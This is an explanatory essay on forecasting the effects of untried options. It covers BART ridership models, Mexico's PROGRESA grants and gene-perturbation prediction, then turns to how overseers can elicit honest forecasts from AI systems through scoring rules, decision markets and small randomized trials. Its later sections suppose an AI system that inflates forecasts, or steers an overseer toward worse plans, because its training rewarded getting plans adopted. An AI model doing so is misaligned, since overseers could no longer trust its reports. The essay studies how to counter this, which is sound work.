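The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, opened in the early 1970s. While it was under construction, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would take it to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that planners then relied on gravity models, which treat the flow of travellers between two zones like the gravitational attraction between two bodies. Such models could hardly predict the effect of a new kind of transport, so he proposed modelling individual travellers' choices instead.

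His colleague Kenneth Train describes one of the resulting models in detail in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). Train used data on 771 workers from before BART service was available. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The model scores each option with a weighted sum of its travel times, its cost and some facts about the household. Under the softmax formula described earlier, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score.

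The model predicts probabilities because workers with the same travel times and costs can still choose differently. In his chapter of *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (Brown, 1978), McFadden gives attitudes to privacy as an example of an influence on the choice that planners usually don't observe.

Train chose the weights that made the workers' actual choices most probable. The last column below shows how each weight affects the odds of choosing an option over any other.

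| Attribute of the round trip | Weight per minute | Ten more minutes multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | −0.0689 | 0.50 |
| Time in a car | −0.0644 | 0.53 |
| Waiting at transfers | −0.0538 | 0.58 |
| Interval between departures of the first bus | −0.0318 | 0.73 |
| Cost, in minutes of after-tax wages | −0.0284 | 0.75 |
| Time on board a bus | −0.0259 | 0.77 |

Dividing the weight on walking by the weight on cost gives 2.43, so workers behaved as if a minute of walking cost them 2.43 minutes' pay.

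Nobody had ridden BART, but people had walked, waited, paid fares and sat in vehicles, in amounts that varied from worker to worker. Train could therefore calculate BART's times and costs for each worker and apply the weights he already had. Suppose a commuter's score is 0 for driving and −1 for the bus. The exponentials of these scores are 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives a 73% probability of driving and 27% of taking the bus. If BART then opens and matches the bus except that it saves 20 minutes on board, at a weight of 0.0259 per minute, its score is −1 + 20 × 0.0259 = −0.48 and its exponential is 0.62. The probabilities become 50% for driving, 19% for the bus and 31% for BART.

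In this example BART takes the same proportion of travellers from driving as from the bus. The formula always has this effect, because adding a new option never changes the ratio between the old options' shares. Statisticians call this property *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. Train could not have forecast demand for the new options without this assumption, but it may be false, because bus riders might switch to BART more readily than drivers would.

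Train also had to make an assumption about the factors the scores don't measure, such as comfort and safety. For existing options, a constant in the score captures the average effect of these factors, but estimating one for BART would have required data on BART passengers. He used the bus constants instead, giving BART reached on foot or by bus the constant for a bus reached on foot, and BART reached by car the constant for a bus reached by car.

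### Two comparisons with the actual shares

McFadden reports that his team predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips and that it carried 6.2% in 1975. The official forecast had been about 15%. Train's paper shows where the 6.3% and 6.2% come from. It contains two comparisons, one covering every way to travel and one leaving out BART reached on foot. All figures are percentages of workers.

| Way to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without BART on foot | Actual |
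|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | left out | left out |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The shares McFadden published for driving, sharing rides, buses and BART all match the second comparison. With every option included, the model predicted that BART would carry 12.3% of these workers. This was nearly twice the actual share of 6.8%, and closer to the official forecast. The model's prediction of how many people would walk to a station was off by a factor of 12.

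Leaving out the failed option is a fair way to test the rest of the model. Because the formula keeps the ratios between options fixed, its predictions for people who didn't walk to BART are still valid, provided it is right about everything else. But before BART opened, nobody would have known which option to leave out, so a planner would have had to use the full forecast.

Even the second comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Four people in the sample walked to BART, which implies a sample of about 635. At that size, the standard error of BART's actual share is about one percentage point, so agreement to within 0.1 points is partly luck. The model also predicted too few people driving alone and too many taking buses.

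The weights came from data collected before BART, but Train calculated these shares for workers surveyed after it opened, using travel times simulated for 1975. He was therefore testing whether old choices predict new ones when the analyst knows roughly what service the new system provides, whereas a forecast made years earlier also has to predict that service.

Train considered several explanations for the errors. If the fixed ratios were to blame, models without that property should have done much better. The two he tried still overpredicted the total use of buses and BART by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model. He then fitted a model to the choices people made after BART opened, and found no significant differences between BART and the bus in how people valued a minute of walking, waiting or riding. But BART reached on foot now needed a constant well below that of the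 bus. Something the scores left out made people avoid that option, and data from before BART opened could not have shown how much it mattered.

Part of the error came from a mistake in the data. The simulated network for 1975 used walking times from a plan for 1980, which included many bus lines that did not yet exist, so the walks to the bus were too short. This would explain why the model still predicted too many bus riders after Train removed the option of walking to BART. He calls his conclusions tentative.

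McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus once BART was running.

Train's fitted model gave reason for caution about the constants. For a household with two drivers and a car for each, with all times and costs equal, the modeled odds of choosing a bus reached by car were only about 0.3 times those of choosing a bus reached on foot. Existing options could therefore differ by a factor of three for reasons other than time and cost, and a careful forecaster might have allowed for the same uncertainty about BART. Dividing and multiplying the odds by three turns the 7.5% forecast for BART on foot into a range of roughly 3% to 20%, which still excludes the true share of 0.6%.

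### A grant that works like a lower wage

In the late 1990s, Mexico's government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school, under a programme called PROGRESA. It chose at random which villages would get the grants first, so researchers could measure the effect directly. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin asked whether they could have predicted that effect. Their 2002 paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, presents a method for evaluating policies that differ radically from existing ones.

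They fitted their model only to families who had never received money for sending a child to school, namely those in the comparison villages and those in the programme villages before the payments began. The data therefore had no overlap for the grant itself.

But families did differ in how much money they gave up when a child went to school. A child who attends school can't earn a full wage, and child wages varied. Suppose that the parents earn y, the child could earn w, and the grant is g. Then the family's income is

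y + w if the child works, and y + g if the child attends school

A family that gets no grant, in which the parents earn y + g and the child could earn w − g, faces the same financial choice as the family offered the grant. Its income is also y + w if the child works and y + g if the child attends school. For example, if the parents earn 1,000 pesos, the child could earn 400 and the grant is 150, the family has 1,400 pesos if the child works and 1,150 if the child attends school. A family without a grant whose parents earn 1,150 and whose child could earn 250 has the same two possible incomes. If the record contains enough such families, their school attendance predicts what the first family will do when the grant arrives.

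This is overlap between features, as in the methods that describe an action by what it does. The overlap fails if the grant is larger than the child's wage, which an analyst can check in advance. The matching family would then need a child with a negative wage, and no such family exists, so the forecast has to rely on the form of the model.

The calculation also assumes that a peso of grant and a peso of forgone wages affect the decision equally. This could be wrong even if all the wage figures are correct. PROGRESA paid the mothers, who may spend money differently from a child who earns it. Paying for schooling may also persuade parents that school is worthwhile, an effect that wage differences between villages don't have. The forecaster needs to know how the new policy enters the decision, just as Marschak's firm knew how a tax enters its profits.

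Todd and Wolpin's model is more elaborate than this comparison of families. It represents parents' decisions over time about whether to have children and whether to send each child to school. Todd and Wolpin compared its predictions with the difference between the randomised groups, and report in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006) that the predicted impacts "track the experimental results".

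That agreement is good evidence for the assumption about pesos, since a large extra effect of the grants would have made the forecast too low. A forecast sealed before the experiment would have been stronger evidence. Researchers had been analysing the experimental data since at least January 2001, when the first version of another study of the programme was dated, so the results were available while Todd and Wolpin were developing their model. They did not fit the model to those results, but available results can still influence a modeller's choices, such as which version of the model to publish.

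*Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) estimates its model using data from the programme villages. Because these data include families who received grants, an analyst can estimate the effects of grants and wages separately instead of assuming they are equal and opposite. However, the experiment is then no longer an independent check on the forecast.

Todd and Wolpin also used their model to predict the programme's effects after the experiment ended and the effects of grants that Mexico had not offered. The randomised comparison doesn't check these predictions, but the model's success in that comparison makes them more credible, particularly for grants of similar size paid in the same way.

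### Genes that nobody had switched on or off

Railways and national school programmes are rare, and each takes years to evaluate. Cell biologists can make many forecasts of untried interventions and check them quickly. In a *gene perturbation* experiment, they turn a gene in living cells up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs, so laboratories will never try more than a small fraction of the combinations.

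Several groups have built deep-learning models to predict the results of untried perturbations. Some of these are *foundation models*, which first learn general patterns from data on very large numbers of cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, with deliberately simple rules. The deep-learning models did not outperform the simple rules (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*).

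One test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Deep-learning models were trained on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, and then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. They were compared with a simple rule that added the effects of the two genes, measured on a logarithmic scale. If activating one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 1.0 and activating another raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. The rule used no data on pairs, but its errors were smaller than those of every deep-learning model.

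Adding the genes' separate effects gives the wrong answer when the two genes interact. If both act through the same switch, the second may add nothing once the first has flipped it, and the rise will be 1.0. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify such departures from the sum. None did so better than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells, so the models gave little help where adding fails.

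In a harder test, models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that were missing from the training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than a simple linear model, or than predicting the average effect of the training perturbations. The linear model did best when it could use data on perturbations of the same genes in another cell type. The genes were then new only to the cell type being tested, as a treatment may be new to one hospital but already used in others.

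Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that the error measures common in such comparisons favor predictions close to the average, and that deep-learning models do beat uninformative rules when the measure is better calibrated. Suppose that a gene's activity rises by 1 in a fifth of perturbations and doesn't change in the rest. Always predicting 0.2 gives a mean squared error of 0.16. A model that predicts a rise in a fifth of cases and is right about half of those has an error of 0.20, because it predicts a false rise in 10% of cases and misses a real one in another 10%. The model scores worse, although only the model would help a biologist find perturbations that activate the gene.

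The objection applies mainly to comparisons with the average. A model can beat the average and still do worse than adding the effects of two genes, because the sum contains specific information about both. The dispute also shows that a forecast can help an overseer choose among untried options even if it estimates their values poorly. The outcome model for credit-card data was useful in this way in the earlier experiments.

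### Recombined attributes and new mechanisms

One would expect forecasts to do better when the new option recombines attributes that varied in the record, and worse when it works through something that the record doesn't contain. The cases mostly fit this:

| New option | What had varied in the record | What had never occurred | Result of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, reached by car or bus | Times and costs of travel | Riding BART | 6.3% predicted, 6.2% actual |
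| BART, reached on foot | The same | Riding BART, and whatever put walkers off | 7.5% predicted, 0.6% actual |
| Grants for attending school | Child wages and family incomes | Payment for attendance | Tracked the experiment |
| Two genes activated together | Each gene by itself | The pair | Adding the effects beat every deep-learning model |
| A gene missing from the data | Other genes | Any perturbation of that gene | No consistent gain over simple rules |

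The last two rows are the clearest evidence, because each result summarises many interventions and the same researchers tested the same kinds of model in both. When the effect of each gene in a pair was known, more elaborate methods struggled to improve on simply adding the two effects. For a gene with no data, the average of other genes' effects was competitive with those methods, so they had learned little specific to the new gene.

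The first two rows show how hard it is to apply the distinction in advance. Before BART opened, walking to a station and driving to one looked equally like recombinations of familiar attributes, and Train calculated both from the same weights. He learned that walkers were different only afterwards, when he fitted a model to their choices. If an analyst classifies an option as a new mechanism because the forecast failed, the rule can never be wrong and doesn't help an overseer judge the next plan.

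Before the trial, an analyst can check whether the forecast needs a constant, or some other quantity, that could only have come from people who used the option. The BART forecast did, and so does a forecast that treats grants and wages as equivalent, because it assumes that any special effect of a grant is zero. The analyst can also hide one of the existing options from the model and predict its use from the others. Train's data would have allowed this for the bus reached by car, although only 30 workers had chosen it. A model that couldn't predict the use of that option from the other three would have been a poor guide to BART.

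Plan C resembles a longer journey on a familiar bus if it consists of three sessions of a physiotherapy that patients have already received in courses of one or two. It is closer to the gene with no data if it is a drug that acts on a part of the body no earlier drug has affected. Many plans would contain both kinds of component. The BART forecast suggests checking each component separately, because a total can look right when its parts are wrong, and one large error can spoil an otherwise accurate total.

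### The forecasts that people remember

The BART forecast became famous as a success. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* summarizes it with the official forecast of 15%, McFadden's forecast of 6.3% and the actual figure of 6.2%. Train's full comparison, which includes a figure of 12.3%, is much less well known.

Later forecasts for American railways were far less accurate. Pickrell (1990), in *Urban Rail Transit Projects*, studied ten projects built with federal money and found ridership forecasts for nine. Washington's system had 28% fewer riders than forecast, and the other eight fell short by between 54% and 85%. For three of these eight, in Portland, Buffalo and Sacramento, the forecast was for a year that had not yet arrived, so ridership still had time to grow. Excluding those three, five of the remaining six had less than half the riders forecast.

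These railways had familiar attributes too, so recombination doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Planners had assumed more frequent and faster trains than the cities went on to run, and better connecting buses. Pickrell estimates that errors in such inputs typically explain less than half of the shortfall. He suspects that much of the rest came from the structure of the models and from how planners applied them and interpreted the results. BART's own planners also overestimated ridership. They expected 258,500 riders in 1975, but 131,400 came, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). The magazine also reports that few later forecasts for other cities came close, although McFadden's models were available to anyone.

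Selection can explain both patterns. Pickrell looked at the forecasts local officials had relied on when they chose a project over its alternatives. Choosing this way favours projects with overestimated ridership, just as an AI system that searches for the highest predicted outcome tends to pick an overrated plan. McFadden's team, by contrast, was not choosing between projects or promoting a railway.

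Famous forecasts are biased in the other direction, because people retell the ones that came true. Suppose 20 teams each make a forecast, and their errors are spread evenly between −50% and +50%. Each team has a 4% chance of being within 2% of the truth, and the chance that at least one is that close is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Someone who hears only about the best forecast would think the method far more accurate than it is.

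The gene experiments are much less exposed to this problem. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored every pair they held back, including those the models got wrong, so readers can see how often the forecasts fail. An organisation that asks AI systems for new plans could keep a similar record by writing down each forecast before the trial and scoring all of them afterwards. It would still have no results for the plans it decided not to try.

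## What the AI's own forecasts and small trials can add

An AI system that proposes a plan can usually forecast its result too, and the forecast may be good even if the record doesn't determine that result. Suppose plan C is a new drug, and the system has worked out from chemistry and physiology that the drug should succeed in 90% of cases. The hospital's outcome data for A and B contain none of that knowledge.

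The overseer sees only the number 0.9. A system could report the same number if it was guessing or if its training had rewarded it for getting its plans adopted. The overseer might rely on the forecast because of how the system is rewarded, because its past forecasts were accurate, or because a trial of the plan gave a similar result.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and the outcome that followed into a number. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who gives success a probability of p receives

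2p − p² − (1 − p)² after a success

2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² after a failure

Suppose the forecaster believes the plan has a 90% chance of success. Reporting 0.9 has an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for reporting 1 and 0.64 for reporting 0.6. A report that differs from the belief by d lowers the expected score by 2d², so only an honest report maximizes it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls such a rule *strictly proper*. A rule that always pays $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same amount.

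A strictly proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to report its actual estimate, but that estimate may still be wrong. If developers use the score as a training reward, they also push the system towards better predictions, at least for the kinds of outcome they score.

### Forecasts that influence the decision

A forecast of how well a plan will work can determine whether anyone tries it. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the result of every option, the decision-maker picks one, and the market scores only the forecasts for that option. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that such a market can reward experts for lying.

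Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays the expert for any improvement in the forecast for the option it picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and pays nothing, because the expert didn't improve wind's forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting solar's forecast.

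Picking the other option occasionally fixes this, but only if the company also divides each payment by the chance it had of picking that option:

| How the company picks and pays | Expected payment for honesty | For the lie about wind |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the option with the better forecast | 0 | 0.22 |
| Picks it 90% of the time, pays the plain score | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Picks it 90% of the time, divides the score by the chance of that pick | 0.22 | −0.10 |

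In the last row, the company picks wind only 10% of the time after hearing the lie, but when it does, the penalty for the false forecast is ten times as large.

The general result comes from an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). A score that strictly rewards accuracy on every option exists if and only if every option always has some chance of being picked. Write d(a) for the chance of picking option a. Dividing by it works because the expected payment is

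Σₐ d(a) × [1 / d(a)] × (expected score of the forecast for a)

= Σₐ (expected score of the forecast for a)

The chances cancel, so the expert can't gain by influencing the choice and does best by being accurate about every option.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the overseer never uses plan C. Two forecasters agree about everything except C, which one believes succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. C's outcome never affects the score, so any report has the same expected score for both forecasters. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. This is the same argument as the two-worlds proof, with two beliefs in place of two worlds.

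The condition is positivity, and dividing by d(a) is importance weighting. Unlike a propensity, which describes what people did in the past, d(a) is the overseer's own chance of using a plan in the future. Nobody can add plan C to the old records, but an overseer can decide to use it in 5% of cases from now on.

This form of the theorem covers markets with several forecasters. With a single forecaster, some rules that occasionally give an option no chance of being chosen also work, but Chen and colleagues (2014) show that such cases are probably too rare to matter in practice.

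Random choice sometimes forces the decision-maker to take an option it expects to be bad, possibly the worst one. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 100, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest picking the preferred option as often as the budget for payments allows. An overseer who compares 100 plans and splits 5% of cases evenly among the 99 less promising ones would have to multiply those plans' scores by about 2,000.

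The result also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Craig Boutilier, studies experts who benefit from a particular decision. It proposes compensating them for what they lose when the decision goes against them, so they have no reason to manipulate it. To compensate an AI system this way, an overseer would need to know what the system's training had led it to favour, and how strongly.

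### When the overseer only uses the recommended plan

Many overseers will not want to pick plans at random. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what an overseer can learn by always following the system's recommendation.

Scoring the forecast for the recommended plan with the quadratic rule would be a mistake, because the system could raise its expected score by recommending a worse plan whose result is easier to predict. An honest forecast for plan B, which succeeds 70% of the time, has an expected score of 0.58, while an honest forecast for a plan that is certain to fail scores 1.

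The solution is to give the system a stake in the result by letting it buy shares that each pay 1 if the recommended plan succeeds. The price starts at 0 and always equals the number of shares bought so far, fractions included, so m shares cost m²/2 in total. A system that expects a success rate of 0.9 buys until the price reaches 0.9, which reveals its forecast. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9²/2 = 0.405. It would expect 0.245 from Plan B and nothing from a plan certain to fail, so it gains most by recommending the plan it expects to do best.

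This doesn't contradict the full-support result, because the overseer learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about which plan is best and about that plan's expected value. If a treatment can end in recovery, lasting damage or death, the overseer learns the average value of these outcomes but can't strictly reward an honest answer about the chance of death. Any reward for predicting more than the average would again favour plans with predictable results. Forecasts for plans the system didn't recommend earn nothing.

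A second AI system can supply some of what is missing by forecasting the full range of outcomes, including the chance of death, after the first system has made a recommendation that nobody can overrule. The ordinary quadratic score works for the second system because its forecast can't affect the choice. But an overseer who asks about the chance of death will probably want to cancel the plan if the forecast is high. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains, ordinary scoring fails when the advice determines which outcome anyone observes. If a warning always led to cancellation, nobody would find out whether it was justified.

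Paying the second system when the plan fails isn't a good fix. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure unless the other experts can rule out some of what that expert might report. An expert who could profit from failure would have a reason to steer the overseer towards a bad plan.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several systems compete, so that one can gain only what the others lose. The overseer considers the most favourable forecast for each plan and picks the plan that looks best. A system that exaggerates a plan's prospects loses to a rival with a more accurate forecast once the result is known. If the systems have the same beliefs, the overseer picks the plan they consider best and gets an honest forecast of its outcomes. Forecasts for the plans not taken still don't affect the score, so the systems have no reason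 to lie about them or to take care over them.

### Accuracy on familiar plans

A system's accurate forecasts for familiar treatments can't show an overseer that its forecast for C, an untried treatment, is right. Suppose the system has forecast the results of hundreds of familiar treatments, was usually within 0.02 of the true success rate, and now gives C a success rate of 0.9. Another system could have made exactly the same forecasts for the familiar treatments, and so have the same past accuracy, but give C a success rate of 0.1.

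The BART model was similarly accurate about some passengers and far off about those who walked to the station.

Past forecasts for plans that were new at the time are better evidence, and the overseer can use them even if each plan was tried only once. Suppose the system gave each of 100 new plans a 0.9 chance of success. If its forecasts were accurate, about 90 should have succeeded. If only 70 did, its forecasts for new plans are about 0.2 too high, and the overseer can lower the next one accordingly.

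This reasoning assumes that the next plan resembles the new plans already tried. Trials of a hundred new drug doses would provide little evidence about a plan to reorganise the hospital, and a more capable successor to the system may propose plans of a different kind. Overseers also mostly try plans with good forecasts. If the system's forecasts are too pessimistic about some kinds of plan, overseers will reject those plans and never discover the error.

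### The best-looking of many plans

The plan with the highest forecast tends to be overrated, as in the earlier example with 1,000 plans. The effect is large even with 100 plans. If every plan is truly worth 0.50 and the forecasts have independent random errors with a typical size of 0.10, the largest overestimate averages about 2.5 times that size, or 0.25, so the winning plan looks worth about 0.75.

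Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who argued that a decision-maker should expect disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2020) discusses their argument in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses the case in which all candidates are equally good, so the whole excess comes from selection.

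The excess grows slowly with the number of plans. With the same errors, the highest forecast among three equally good plans is about 0.58, and among 30 it is about 0.70. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the excess for 30 options at about two standard deviations. If the forecasts share some of their errors, choosing the highest one produces a smaller excess, but every forecast may then be wrong in the same direction.

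Real differences between the plans also reduce the excess. Based on the figures in Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, if three plans are truly worth 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 and the typical error is 0.10, the chosen plan's forecast is about 0.054 too high on average, and the system picks the best plan 73% of the time. The original 2006 paper reported less than half that excess because of an error in its simulation.

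The usual remedy is to pull each forecast towards the average for plans of its type:

adjusted forecast = average + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (forecast − average)

where s is the typical spread of the plans' true values and e is the typical forecast error. If all the plans are truly equal, s is 0 and the adjusted forecast is 0.50 for every one of them. If both s and e are 0.10, the best-looking of 100 plans has a forecast of about 0.85 and an adjusted forecast of about 0.68. Choosing it is still a good idea, since an average plan is worth only 0.50. But an overseer who took 0.85 at face value would also prefer it to a well-tested plan worth 0.75, and that would usually be a mistake.

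For new kinds of plan, the overseer has to guess s and e or estimate them from earlier forecasts for new plans. Rewards for accuracy help a little. A system that bought shares in the winning plan up to a price of 0.75 when its true value was 0.50 would earn about 0.09 on average instead of 0.125, so repeated scoring would push it towards making the adjustment itself. Fresh outcomes are a more direct check because luck in the original forecasts doesn't affect them. Li's benchmark showed how much reusing the same data can inflate a policy's estimated value.

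### Trying the plan in some cases

The overseer can collect such outcomes by using plan C in a small, random share of cases. This restores positivity. Random selection also means that the overseer knows the propensity exactly and that no hidden cause can influence which cases get C.

The number of trials depends on the precision required. With n trials, the standard error of a success rate is at most √(0.25 / n), and the true rate lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the observed one 95% of the time. For a margin of 0.1,

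n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

| Margin of error | Trials of plan C | Total cases if 5% get plan C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96 | 1,920 |
| 0.05 | 384 | 7,680 |
| 0.01 | 9,604 | 192,080 |

The AI system from the earlier examples uses C in 40% of cases, so if we know C's success rate to within 0.1, we know the system's value to within 0.04, apart from the small uncertainty about B.

Some questions need far fewer trials. The system beats the people only if C succeeds more than 30% of the time, and at that rate ten failures in a row would happen less than 3% of the time. An overseer who saw ten failures could stop there. Detecting a small difference takes more trials. If C succeeds 75% of the time and B 70%, it takes about 1,250 cases of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

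If the system uses C mainly for severe cases, the trial has to include severe cases. An overseer who wants a separate answer for each of ten patient types needs about 96 trials per type.

A good forecast can replace some trials. If the overseer knows that the system's forecasts for new plans have a typical error of 0.10, one forecast is about as informative as 25 trials, which also give a standard error of 0.10. The overseer can also use forecasts to choose which plans to test. Testing 100 plans to within 0.1, at 96 trials each, would take 9,600 trials, while testing only the five most promising would take 480.

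The same approach works for a system that never proposes the same plan twice. The overseer assigns 96 random cases to the system, carries out whatever it proposes, and records how many succeed. The success rate estimates the value of the system's policy to within 0.1. As with self-play in Go, the data come from the system's own decisions. The estimate doesn't show which plans were good, and it applies only while the system and the cases stay the same.

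### Plans that a small trial can't settle

Some plans can be tried only once, such as a company's merger with its main rival or a country's adoption of a new constitution. After a single success, an overseer can say with 95% confidence only that the plan's chance of success was above 5%. Rewarding the system for accurate forecasts can still work for such a plan, because the incentive depends on what the system expects to happen. But one result isn't enough to judge whether the forecast was good, so the overseer could also look at the system's forecasts for other one-off plans, if they are similar enough.

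Some plans take decades to produce the results they aim for. A school reform may aim to raise earnings at age 40, and a drug may be meant to prevent dementia 30 years later. Even a trial with thousands of participants can't provide those results any sooner, and the AI system that proposed the plan will be long out of date when they arrive. Researchers can measure something earlier, such as exam scores or a protein in the blood, but they have to assume that it predicts the later outcome as well under the new plan as it did under previous ones. A system that searches for plans with good early results may find some that improve exam scores without improving earnings.

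Random trials are also unsuitable if the plan could cause serious and irreversible harm. For example, an overseer shouldn't release a modified virus in 1% of cities to find out whether it spreads. Even an acceptable trial may miss rare harms. If none of 96 patients dies from a treatment, the death rate could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a death. Excluding dangerous plans from random choice is sensible, but it removes the strict reward for accurate forecasts about them, and an overseer needs accuracy most for those plans.

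Finally, a plan can work in a small trial and fail when everyone uses it. Suppose a navigation system sends 1% of drivers down a quiet side street and saves each of them ten minutes. If it sent every driver that way, the street would jam and nobody would save any time. Similarly, a shop may gain sales when it lowers its prices for a few customers, but lose them again when it lowers prices for everyone and its competitors respond. Adding drivers or customers to the same small trial would only make the estimate of the small-scale effect more precise.

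Researchers can sometimes avoid this by randomly assigning whole towns instead of individuals, so that the plan runs at full scale in each town that gets it. But each town then counts as roughly one trial, and estimating the share of towns where the plan succeeds to within 0.1 would take about 96 towns. Such a trial would still miss effects that appear only when the whole country adopts the plan, such as a change in national wages.
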